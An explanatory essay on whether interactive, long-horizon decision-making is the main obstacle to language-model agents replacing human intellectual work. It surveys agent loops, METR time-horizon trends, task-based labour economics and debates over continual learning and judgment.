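# Interactive decision-making as the next bottleneck to replacing human intellectual work with language models

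## What interactive decision-making means and why it is called the next bottleneck

Interactive decision-making means choosing a series of actions, where each choice changes the situation and what the chooser can learn next. People who run negotiations, building projects or shops do this constantly. For example, a negotiator who opens with a low offer changes what the other side will accept and reveal, and has to take those changes into account when choosing the next offer. Drafting a memo from a folder of notes involves little of this, because it is a self-contained task in which the instructions and materials are complete at the start and the work ends with one document.

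Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting text, and they now match professionals on many self-contained written tasks. An influential argument holds that acting is the next hurdle, and that if developers could automate interactive decision-making in general, autonomous systems could take over much intellectual work. The argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The technological claim is that present systems most lack skill at acting, and the economic claim is that they would replace workers once they had it.

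### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model by itself only turns text into text. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it is relatively straightforward to make the model act by adding a simple program, called scaffolding, that reads the model's output as a command and carries it out.

At each turn, the program gives the model a goal, the available actions and the latest information from the environment. The model writes an action, such as a search query, a line of code or a purchase order. The program executes the action and adds the result, which may be a web page, an error message or a supplier's confirmation, to the record of everything so far. The model then receives the updated record and writes the next action. The loop stops when the model reports that the work is finished or reaches a limit on turns.

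In *AutoPlan* (2023), an early method for "interactive decision-making tasks", the model produces a text action and receives a text observation at every step. The model may also write down a thought before acting, an idea taken from the earlier method ReAct. The thought doesn't change the outside world, but it stays in the record and so influences the next action.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) applies the loop to something close to a real job. It puts language models in charge of buying for a simulated wholesaler of fresh produce over 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with a status dashboard and its own notebook from earlier days. It can make up to 60 tool calls to query sales records, read suppliers' quotes, place orders and decide which customers to protect against shortages. After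 it ends the morning, fixed rules determine the rest of the day, as trucks arrive, shoppers buy and expired stock goes to waste. A full run can contain 5,400 tool calls, and the score, the change in the value of the business, comes only after the last day.

### The formal picture

Computer scientists describe such situations as a partially observable Markov decision process. The state is everything true of the setting at a given moment, which for the wholesaler includes the number of shoppers who left because a shelf was empty. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, which here includes the sales records but not the number of lost shoppers. The action is what the agent does next. A transition rule, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on the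 observations and actions so far. For a language-model agent, the model itself is the policy. The reward is a number that scores how things are going or how they ended.

Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps t. The discount factor γ is below one, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation to distinguish an agent's work from a chatbot's single answers. Tuning a chatbot on human preferences is a decision process with one step. The state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The episode ends once the response receives a score r(a), so a bad response cannot affect any later state. An agent takes more than one step, the state changes under uncertainty, and the value of an action depends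 on the states it leads to.

*A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) compares interactive tasks by how much of the state the agent can see, whether rewards arrive along the way, and how directly the instruction specifies the goal. For example, an assistant asked to play a playlist long enough for today's workout must first find out how long the workout is. The formal model also assumes that someone can write down the reward. This is easy for a chess game or a quarter's profit but harder for a sound legal strategy or a well-run team, and much of the disagreement about automation starts with this difficulty.

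### Three difficulties under one name

The phrase "interactive decision-making" combines three difficulties: many dependent steps, an environment that responds to actions and hides information, and choices whose quality becomes clear late or never. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lists much the same difficulties as the special challenges of training agents. They need separate treatment because progress on one may bring little progress on the others. A long software migration with good tests has thousands of dependent steps, with quick feedback at each. A hiring decision is a single step, but the employer may wait a year to learn whether it was right and never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

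Dependent steps are difficult partly because the chance of failure accumulates. CSET pointed out that if an agent has some chance of failing at each step and one error can undermine the whole plan, longer plans fail more often. With 99% success per step and no way to repair a mistake, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time; with 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real agents do better than this formula predicts when they notice and repair their mistakes, and worse when their errors cause further errors. The evaluation group METR measures the combined effect as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do it. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

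An agent could carry out every step correctly and still do badly because it misread a setting that responds to its actions and hides information. When the wholesaler's shelves run empty, the records show low sales, which look just like low demand. When restaurants receive less than they ordered, they order less in the following weeks, and after three weeks of 10% shortfalls the wholesaler has lost about two-thirds of their business. The agent's own earlier choices have therefore helped produce the evidence it is reading. Dealing with people adds to the problem. In *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay, the computer scientist Shunyu Yao observed that tests usually hand over a task once and collect a result, whereas customer service means engaging with the customer throughout. He added that a human engineer gets better at a company's code as she works on it, while tests treat each problem as if it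 were the agent's first.

Late or missing feedback matters most where a choice is hardest to score. For example, *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding* points out that evidence on which research ideas are good is sparse and arrives long after someone has had them. Choosing a research idea is a judgment task, meaning that the quality of the choice becomes clear late, is disputed or is hard to score automatically. In a checkable task, such as writing code that comes with tests, a program can score the result quickly.

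Strong models still struggle when these difficulties combine. In the wholesale simulation, only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes and never adapts. Bansal and colleagues also examined 323 runs in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The models connected falling orders with their own shortfalls, in writing, in 21.4% of those runs, but went on to protect all their customers within three days in only 3.7%. The comparison with the fixed rule is slightly unfair to the models, because the rule has a built-in correction for unrecorded demand that the models had to work out for themselves. The gap between diagnosis and action is the more telling result, and it does not depend on that comparison.

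### Why predicting text does not teach acting

A language model first learns to imitate human writing by training on vast amounts of it, predicting each next word from the words before it. Researchers knew about imitation's weakness in long sequences before language models could hold a conversation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε, because one mistake can put it in a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow and errs again. With ε at 1% and 20 steps, the bound allows four mistakes, while independent errors would give 0.2.

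That is a worst case, but one known example of it resembles how language models train and write. A learner practises predicting the next item from the correct previous item, then has to continue from its own output, and its mistakes multiply.

Ross encountered the problem in a racing game, SuperTuxKart. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), a network that copied his play drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross was a good driver who kept to the middle of the road, so his play included few examples of recovery. He fixed this by letting the network drive while he supplied the steering he would have used. After a few laps, it stayed on the track. In the theory, this method keeps the growth of mistakes proportional to T, provided that the expert could recover from a wrong action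 within a few steps. This condition also matters for agents doing other tasks, because they can usually undo a bad edit to a file but can't unsend an offer.

No company has enough people to correct every step a language model might take, so developers turned to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that earn higher scores. In the basic version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model makes several attempts and a scorer gives each one a reward. Training then makes the actions in attempts that score above a baseline more likely, and those in worse attempts less likely. The model therefore practises in situations that its own actions, including its mistakes, create.

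Early experiments suggest that an agent needs both practice and knowledge of language to act well. In his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Language Agents*, Yao (2024) wrote that pre-trained models "are trained to write, not to act". He and his co-workers took GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained it further on records of people playing text adventures, and had it propose actions to a separate reinforcement learner. On 28 games outside GPT-2's training data, the combined system had an average normalised score of 9.4%, compared with 1.8% without reinforcement learning and 6.8% without the language model's general pre-training. In another test, on 12 games, the researchers replaced all the text that the reinforcement learner saw with meaningless codes, and its score rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. It had been memorising the games without using the meaning of the words.

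In 2025, Yao argued in *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning had finally begun to generalise across very different tasks, because models could now reason in words before acting and so use what they had learned from text in each new setting.

Reinforcement learning still needs a score. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers, but Understanding AI notes that judging a poem or a legal brief automatically is much harder. Even when a long task has a score, the learner must work out which of its many choices earned it. *SEED* (2026) starts from this problem, noting that the setting often reports only success or failure at the end, while the model must learn from many small decisions along the way. Reinforcement learning can directly train models to handle dependent steps, and also hidden information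 where a good simulator exists, but it has the least to learn from when feedback is late or missing.

### The language-agent years, 2022 to 2024

Researchers named long-horizon decision-making as the next frontier almost as soon as chatbots became popular. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) concluded that language models at the time lacked many components of robust autonomous decision-making. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) drew a comparison with people, who learn to read and write early in life but become experts only after tens of thousands of hours of trial and error. In April 2023, two software projects that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, caused great excitement. GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable to-do list, but it then tended to make a small mistake and fail to correct it, and its output became more confused. Most users had given up by the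 end of the year.

In July 2023, Yao and Narasimhan proposed three stages of job automation in *Language Agents in the Digital World*. The first covers tedious digital labour, such as filling in forms, routine customer support and fixing bugs, where an agent mainly needs to be reliable. The second covers work that also involves people, such as sales or project management, where an agent needs to communicate and understand what others want. The third covers creative and knowledge work, where an agent has to set its own tasks and explore for a long time with little reward. Instructions become vaguer and rewards scarcer with each stage. They expected commercial use to follow this order, though research could start at any stage.

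The ladder does not closely match the three difficulties. Its top step includes discovering mathematics with a proof checker, which can score a finished proof immediately, while an agent managing a sales relationship, on the step below, may not know for months whether its choices were good. How soon agents can find out whether a choice was good may be a better guide to what they will master than how creative the work looks.

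*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad measurement. It tested 29 models in eight settings: an operating system, a database, a knowledge graph, a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, a simulated household, web shopping and web browsing. Problems took roughly five to 50 rounds. GPT-4 led with an overall score of 4.01, against averages of 2.32 for commercial models and 0.51 for open-weight ones, yet Liu and colleagues judged that even GPT-4 was not a practically usable agent. They blamed poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction-following. In some failures, the model broke the required format or picked an action that did not exist; in others, it ran out of rounds or repeated itself. Later suites such as BALROG, a collection of games, required much longer play. The 2024 scores are now only of historical interest, but the diagnosis has persisted, and it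 is the basis for the claim that poor decision-making keeps language models from doing most office work.

### Tasks, jobs and replacement

Whether better agents would replace people also depends on how work is divided. In 2003, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane shifted the study of automation from occupations to tasks, according to *The Agentic Economy* (2026). A task is a specific work activity, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one person holds, along with responsibility for making them fit together. O\*NET, a database of US occupations, contains 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept only the tasks that people do on a computer and more than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

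An AI system can substitute for a person by doing their work, or augment the person by helping them do more. This distinction may already show in employment figures. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) found declines in entry-level employment in occupations where AI use mostly automates work, but no such pattern where it mostly augments work.

Doing a job takes more than doing one task well. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* gives the example of reproducing published research, which agents can now take on. It is a task rather than a job, though it might still change a whole field. *Sequential coherence a bottleneck in automation* uses the example of teaching economics. A database might list that as one task, but it involves planning a syllabus, lecturing, noticing when students are confused, changing course and grading. An AI system might prepare the slides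 and answer factual questions but be unable to deliver a coherent semester. The essay calls the missing ability *sequential coherence* and treats it as important for automating whole occupations. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) studies the same link between tasks from an economic perspective. It arranges each occupation's tasks in their typical order and measures the length of the chains that AI carries out.

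A bottleneck is the step that limits total output once the other steps take little time. Suppose a consultant's project takes ten hours, eight of drafting and two of dealing with the client. If drafting no longer takes any time, the consultant can finish at most five times as many projects and spends the whole working day dealing with clients. According to the influential argument, interactive decisions limit intellectual work in general in the same way. The same change of emphasis appears in a survey by Tencent's Youtu Lab and several Chinese universities. According to The Decoder's *AI won't become a real coworker until it stops answering*, the survey's central question is how a model can reliably turn an intention into finished work, whereas the old question was how it could give a better answer. Another candidate for the bottleneck is the time people spend checking and correcting what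 agents produce.

There are three competing views of this claim. The first is that agents mainly need to stay on course for longer, and will soon do so at the current rate of progress. The second is that handling longer tasks will not by itself enable agents to learn on the job or to judge well when feedback is poor. The third is that the main obstacle lies more in jobs and firms than in the agents. Similarly, the researcher Mertens, quoted by MIT Sloan, expects models to become extremely capable at many tasks by the end of the decade without entire occupations simply disappearing.

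## First view: agents need to stay on course for longer, and soon will

People who hold the first view think that language models already know most of what office work requires and can perform most of its single steps, but lack the ability to keep a long series of steps on course. They think this ability is general, so an agent that gained it could take on work in most computer-based occupations at once, and that it is improving at a steady, measurable rate. Much of the evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reports that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also wrote that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any one action.

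### Carrying out a known plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this diagnosis by removing the need for knowledge and planning. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

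Those models had to answer without reasoning in words first. When Sinha and colleagues tested models that do reason first, and asked for many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432. Carrying out a plan therefore seems to be a separate skill from knowing what to do, and seems to improve with larger models and more reasoning. The experiment is less informative about office work, where some information is hidden and other people react.

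Because errors accumulate over a long task, small improvements in accuracy might matter a great deal, as Sinha and colleagues also show. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, its chance of finishing falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step therefore has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by 0.9 percentage points, but the more accurate model could handle tasks ten times as long. The philosopher Toby Ord found that a similar mathematical model, with a constant risk of failure, fits METR's results well.

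### Measuring the American task list

The fullest economic version of the view is the 2025 essay on sequential coherence, which came out of a hackathon on the economics of advanced AI. The essay defines sequential coherence as a system's ability to keep the quality of its work consistent over a long sequence of steps or interactions. Tasks with more sequential steps demand more of it. One of the essay's examples is a puzzle by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had models keep track of marbles as people moved them between jars. Each move was trivial, but OpenAI's GPT-4o could handle only 50 to 70 moves, and its later model o1 struggled at 250.

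Nobody has counted the steps in real jobs, so the authors used the time a person would need as a proxy. They took the tasks in O\*NET and kept those that a worker could do remotely, using a classification Matthew Barnett produced for Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, in which GPT-4o classified about 34% of tasks as remote. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how long each task would take, excluding time spent waiting. They also estimated about a hundred durations by hand, using data where they could, and adjusted the choice of model and the prompt until the model's estimates were close enough to their own.

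About 80% of the remote tasks needed eight hours or less. Few needed more than a week, and only a handful more than six months. The authors compared these lengths with METR's trend, counting a task as within reach once the 50% horizon was as long as the task. On this basis, if coherence were the only obstacle, fewer than 20% of tasks would still be out of reach by 2028 and almost none by 2030. They concluded that coherence was a less important bottleneck than they had expected, because it would not last long.

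In four of the five occupation groups with the most remote work, 80% of tasks fit into a working day; architecture and engineering was the exception. Automating 80% of the tasks in all five groups would be worth $3.72 trillion, according to an admittedly simplified calculation. In Barnett's most conservative scenario, fully automating all remote work would double the size of the economy.

### Why the rise would be sudden

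The projected share of automatable tasks rises steeply because so many tasks are of similar length. By Gemini's estimates, half of them take between two and 20 hours. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows tenfold in about 23 months, so it would pass through that range in just under two years, even if the agents' progress did not speed up. The horizon grows for years through lengths at which there is little paid work before it reaches those at which most of the work lies. The essay has the share rising from nearly 20% in 2026 to nearly 100% in 2030. Elsewhere it gives more than 60% for 2026 and does not explain the large discrepancy.

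In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of jump and found little sign of it. They collected more than 12,000 examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks, had a selection of 41 models complete them, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers. The raters considered 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. Success fell only slightly with task length. If the success rate is 60% at one length, the predicted rate for a task ten times as long is about 53%. Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope in METR's data, which was steeper. With that slope, the same formula gives a drop from 60% to about 34%.

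The curve of success rate against task length is so flat that there is no length at which models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The flatness also makes the time horizon a poor guide to how much work becomes automatable, because a small rise in success rates greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. In these data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, much faster than in METR's original trend, but the failure rate took more than two years to halve.

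However, Mertens and colleagues tested self-contained tasks. They put all the necessary information into the prompt and limited answers to 700 words, so the models never had to open a file, use a program or deal with a colleague over several exchanges. Such tasks require little coherence, so someone who holds the first view would predict roughly this flat curve. The finding is good evidence against a sudden jump in written work, but it leaves the question open for work in which the agent has to act.

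It counts more against using human hours as a stand-in for steps. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 49.8%, but the rate did not detectably fall as the tasks got longer. The legal sample had only 600 ratings, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, something other than length seems to make those tasks hard.

### How much the durations can support

The durations in the coherence essay are a model's guesses, and the hundred manual estimates are a weak check on them because they were also used to choose the model and the prompt. For 90% of tasks, the upper end of Gemini's range was no more than ten times the lower end, but some ranges were much wider. Conducting and publishing research could take anything from 40 hours to a year, which the essay describes as a 216-fold difference. That implies a year of 8,640 hours, or 360 days of 24 hours each, so the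 longest estimates seem to mix working time with calendar time. The choice of bound matters for ordinary tasks too. Three-quarters of tasks take a day or less at the lower end of the range, but up to six days at the upper end. At METR's rate of progress, agents would take about a year and a half to cover that sixfold difference.

The two sets of times are also based on different kinds of workers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task in its tests would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no background. The people who do O\*NET tasks usually know their employer's files, customers and habits. If a monthly report takes an experienced employee two hours but would take a newcomer two days, an agent's horizon should be compared with the two days. Correcting for this would move the essay's dates later.

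People who hold the first view have a good answer to all these measurement problems. METR calculated that even a tenfold error in its absolute measurements would change the arrival of a given ability by only about two years, because the trend is so steep. So if the trend continues, bad estimates of duration would mean only that the predicted abilities arrive later than expected.

A more serious objection is that the essay adds up tasks, whereas employers hire people to do jobs. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that the usual way of adding up O\*NET tasks assumes they are separable, meaning that automating one doesn't affect how productively a worker does another. He thinks this is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs. The assumption is a particular problem for a study of coherence, because estimating how long each task takes on its own leaves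 out much of what connects the tasks.

The authors also say that other abilities might matter as much as coherence or more, and they list memory, context, handling images and sound, learning by doing, and cooperation. Their examples show how hard these are to separate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a Pokémon game, it kept trying to talk to opponents it had already beaten and searched solid walls for exits. That looked like a loss of coherence, but Google's Gemini, which seemed to play about equally well, completed a Pokémon game with software that let it see the screen better. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* considers whether longer tasks also require more specialised know-how, though its author finds this relatively unlikely for METR's tasks because models know those fields well.

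### Whether the same training closes the other gaps

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given the most detailed reply to the worry about other bottlenecks. He argues that scaling up roughly the current methods could help an AI company's researchers as much as making them all work ten times faster. He thinks most of the labour in AI research is engineering, so agents that were very fast, good at engineering and only acceptable at choosing experiments could have this effect without matching the best researchers' insight.

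Greenblatt applies similar reasoning to learning at work. He suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning can do the same, using a colleague's feedback or the agent's own assessment of the result. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples to learn from, but he sees both gaps as differences of degree that are shrinking. Developers can also compensate by building more practice settings, spending more on computing, and training a model once and then copying it, so that every copy has what it learned. He concedes that the public evidence of recent improvement in the learning algorithms themselves is not great, and he infers that improvement partly from how much companies stand to gain from it.

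The argument relies partly on the steady trend in AI progress. Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025) describes the straight lines in AI progress as the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better practice environments for reinforcement learning are one such advance. He thought a large AI company could plausibly spend a billion dollars on them, which would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. He expected this spending to keep progress on trend rather than push it above trend. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025), he guessed that performance on software tasks would keep improving fairly smoothly while the computing used for reinforcement learning grew another hundredfold or thousandfold.

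In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT 5 and 2025 so far* (2025), he also suggests that longer horizons might eventually become easier to reach, because people use the same skills on a project of several years as on one of a few months. The skills for a day's or a week's work, by contrast, are not enough for a project of several months. If so, an agent that had learned to manage a project and fix its own mistakes could keep working almost indefinitely.

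By April 2026, Greenblatt thought this had begun to happen in one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes agents completing software engineering projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. The agent first writes a set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program to pass more of them. A bad decision does little damage, because a test fails and the agent tries again. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon for such projects was between a month and several years, as long as they were easy to check and needed few new ideas. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member likewise found that forecasts made in mid-January looked much too conservative by the following month.

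These results strongly support the claim that agents can learn to stay on course, but weaken the claim that this is one general ability. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on easily checked software projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now appeared to be about 20 times as long, possibly more than 100. An ability that carried over freely between kinds of work would not produce such a gap. A reader commenting on *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* attributed much of the success to how easily such projects divide into pieces, and expected less impressive results on work that a manager could not hand to a huge team of people who knew little about the project.

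Greenblatt himself reports that agents' judgment is poor in many fields, improves much more slowly than their general ability to act, and does not transfer well from one field to another. When he tried to automate small safety research projects, bad judgment was the biggest obstacle. He often got around it by having the agents be far more thorough than a person would be, even though much of the extra work had low value.

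## Second view: longer tasks do not bring learning on the job or judgment

METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind its time horizon are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months requires collaboration. It asked whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, given the usual feedback from a manager. It concluded that the question has no right answer, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

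People who hold the second view accept that agents will carry out longer and longer plans. They doubt that this will give an agent what an employee learns in the first six months of a job, or good judgment about decisions whose results come late.

### Learning in the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Language models lack this ability, which is called continual learning. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release, so whatever a model picks up in one session is lost at the end unless someone writes it down.

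Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. He rated them five out of ten. These were short, text-to-text tasks, so difficulty with long tasks can't explain the rating. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs or so. They became good after he rewrote those paragraphs and told it what was wrong, but the model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what his audience liked.

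He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play from those instructions alone. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Bricken had said that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models could do many of the subtasks but could not build up the context that an employee needs.

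This is one user's experience with the models of 2025, in work where taste matters a lot. Replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that some extra training on Patel's own examples would solve the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into a convenient product. He also thought that limits other than a lack of learning usually held agents back. In software engineering, they could not yet match a person who had three hours, which leaves little time for learning on the job. This second reply is weaker now that agents complete much longer software projects, because those other limits matter less and a lack of learning should matter more.

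*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* offers a different reply, that once a user has worked out how to make an AI system do something, they don't have to work it out again. This seems right for work that stays the same, such as formatting transcripts. A solution found once helps less when the customer, the product or the colleagues keep changing.

### Tasks that a newcomer could take over

Ruthenis (2025) made a related argument in *A Bear Case* about the knowledge that a long project builds up. He wrote that real agency means staying on target even after a task has become far more complex than the patterns a model memorised in training. He thought models had barely improved at this. Software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and agents playing games got stuck in loops that they escaped only by accident.

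The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separated two kinds of long task in the discussion of *A Bear Case*. Suppose Alice has worked on a project for months, and Bob, a bright generalist who has never seen it, replaces her. If Bob could carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes, the task is "tag-team-able". Byrnes expected future models to manage such tasks, but he was much more doubtful about projects that depend on a lot of connected private knowledge, such as who is who, why the software has its odd structure and which constraints really matter. None of this is on the internet, so a model has to get it all from its context window, the text it can consider at one time. People are slower than models in the first few minutes, but they keep gaining familiarity for weeks and months.

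Consider an account manager at an advertising agency who looks after a chain of garden centres for a year.

| Work during the year | Could a newcomer continue it from notes? |
|---|---|
| Monthly results report | Yes. Last month's report and the data are enough. |
| Invoices, contract dates, minutes | Yes. |
| Producing an agreed campaign | Mostly. The brief may leave out an idea that the client hated last spring. |
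| Answering a complaint in June | Partly. Notes can list earlier promises but may miss how much patience the client has left. |
| Deciding which requests to resist | Hardly. It depends on who is asking, who pays and which past concessions caused trouble. |
| Proposing a bigger contract in November | Hardly. It draws on a year of talks with people who want different things. |

The work in the first three rows might take up most of the manager's hours, but whether the contract is renewed may depend mainly on the work in the last three. An agent could therefore do most of what fills the manager's day and still be unable to run the account.

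Agencies replace account managers and most clients stay, so the distinction is one of degree. But a human successor knows the client after a few awkward months, while an agent that relies on notes and cannot learn would start every day as a new successor does.

Ruthenis doubted that many real projects are as easy to hand over as Byrnes's first kind. Even when a project is that easy to hand over, the person doing it may not know which details a successor will need. Writing good notes takes some of the understanding that the notes are supposed to replace. The manager has no particular reason in June to record a remark about the finance director that turns out to matter in November.

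The software results of early 2026 fit Byrnes's distinction well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* stresses that the tasks, such as writing a compiler or a web browser, were very well specified. A newcomer could take over such a project by reading the specification and running the tests. But the tests also make the work easy to check, so it is unclear from these cases whether ease of handover or ease of checking explains the results. A better test would be a project with good automatic checks but a long undocumented history, such as replacing a bank's old payment system.

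### Few records of long projects

Models learned to write from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable record of how people carry out long projects step by step. Patel makes this argument about AI that operates a computer through its screen. He quotes the company Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 with only the text available in 1980. Office archives hold emails and finished documents, but they often leave out why someone waited a week before replying or dropped a promising plan.

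Complete records might not be enough either. In March 2026, Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that copying a person who learns is different from learning. A person's brain changes as she works on a project. To predict her behaviour in month six, a model would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes while its own weights stayed fixed.

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from practice instead of records, but longer tasks take longer to score. Patel points out that if a computer task takes two hours, an agent has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The garden-centre account gives one clear result a year, when the client renews or leaves. An agency with 1,000 such accounts would see 1,000 results a year, but each would reflect hundreds of decisions as well as the client's budget and the weather. A simulated client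 could give results within minutes, but the agent would then learn what works on the simulation. The second view therefore treats judgment as a separate problem from task length.

The practice settings that AI companies buy are for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, these purchases are pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. But the purchases could make sense even if models will soon learn on the job, because a company that expected this in three years would still want to sell a good spreadsheet agent now.

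Ruthenis expected practice to produce agents with a fixed horizon. He had thought that models trained to reason would discover a general procedure that let them reason for any length of time. Instead, each new model could reason productively for somewhat longer than the last, and each extension required more training. He predicted that agents would follow the same pattern at steeply rising cost, and that the training would not generalise much beyond areas where results are easy to check. A commenter replied that practice in varied settings should produce general skill at acting. Since then, agents' horizons have grown much faster than Ruthenis expected, but the largest gains have come in software that is easy to check, where he expected training to work best.

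His forecast has been less accurate in mathematics. In *A Bear Case* he expected that longer reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics, and he allowed that if it did, his other predictions might fail too. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in the field. These successes are compatible with his claim about checkable work, because a program can check a proof, but they count against his broader view that models can solve only problems close to those in their training data.

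### Long contexts, notes and teams of agents

The simplest reply is to make the session longer. Patel's model became useful after four paragraphs, so over a year-long session a model might learn what an employee learns. Understanding AI suspects that the attention mechanism in today's leading models will make this difficult. Before producing each new token (a word or piece of a word), a model compares the latest token with every earlier one in its context. A text of n tokens therefore requires roughly n²/2 comparisons, and a context ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many.

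Developers partly avoid this problem by having the model summarise a long session and continue from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a more optimistic view of such written memory. It reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. It predicts that models will keep getting better at using notes, and that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

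Byrnes thinks that notes have a deeper limit. He imagines a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed. He predicts that, even with several textbooks on the subject in its context window, the model would fail to answer difficult questions that go beyond them. To produce a token, a model passes its context through a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the one before. Understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices, and Byrnes argues that this chain of new ideas is too long for one pass through the layers. The model starts the next token with the same weights, so it cannot understand its own notes any better than the textbooks. A student would change as she read the same books, and after a few weeks she would understand them.

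One commenter replied that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to about T × L steps in sequence, because each token carries some of the result back to the first layer. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that are especially easy for it to use. Byrnes's supporters answered that a single token can carry very little of a new concept. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment, so both positions remain predictions.

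The commenter's other point, that models already know most established concepts, may matter more for office work, where they may need to learn little that is deep. The garden-centre account, for example, involves hundreds of private facts but no deep new concepts. Byrnes's argument therefore seems strongest for original science and weaker for ordinary jobs, although he believes it also explains why models struggle with unusual company software.

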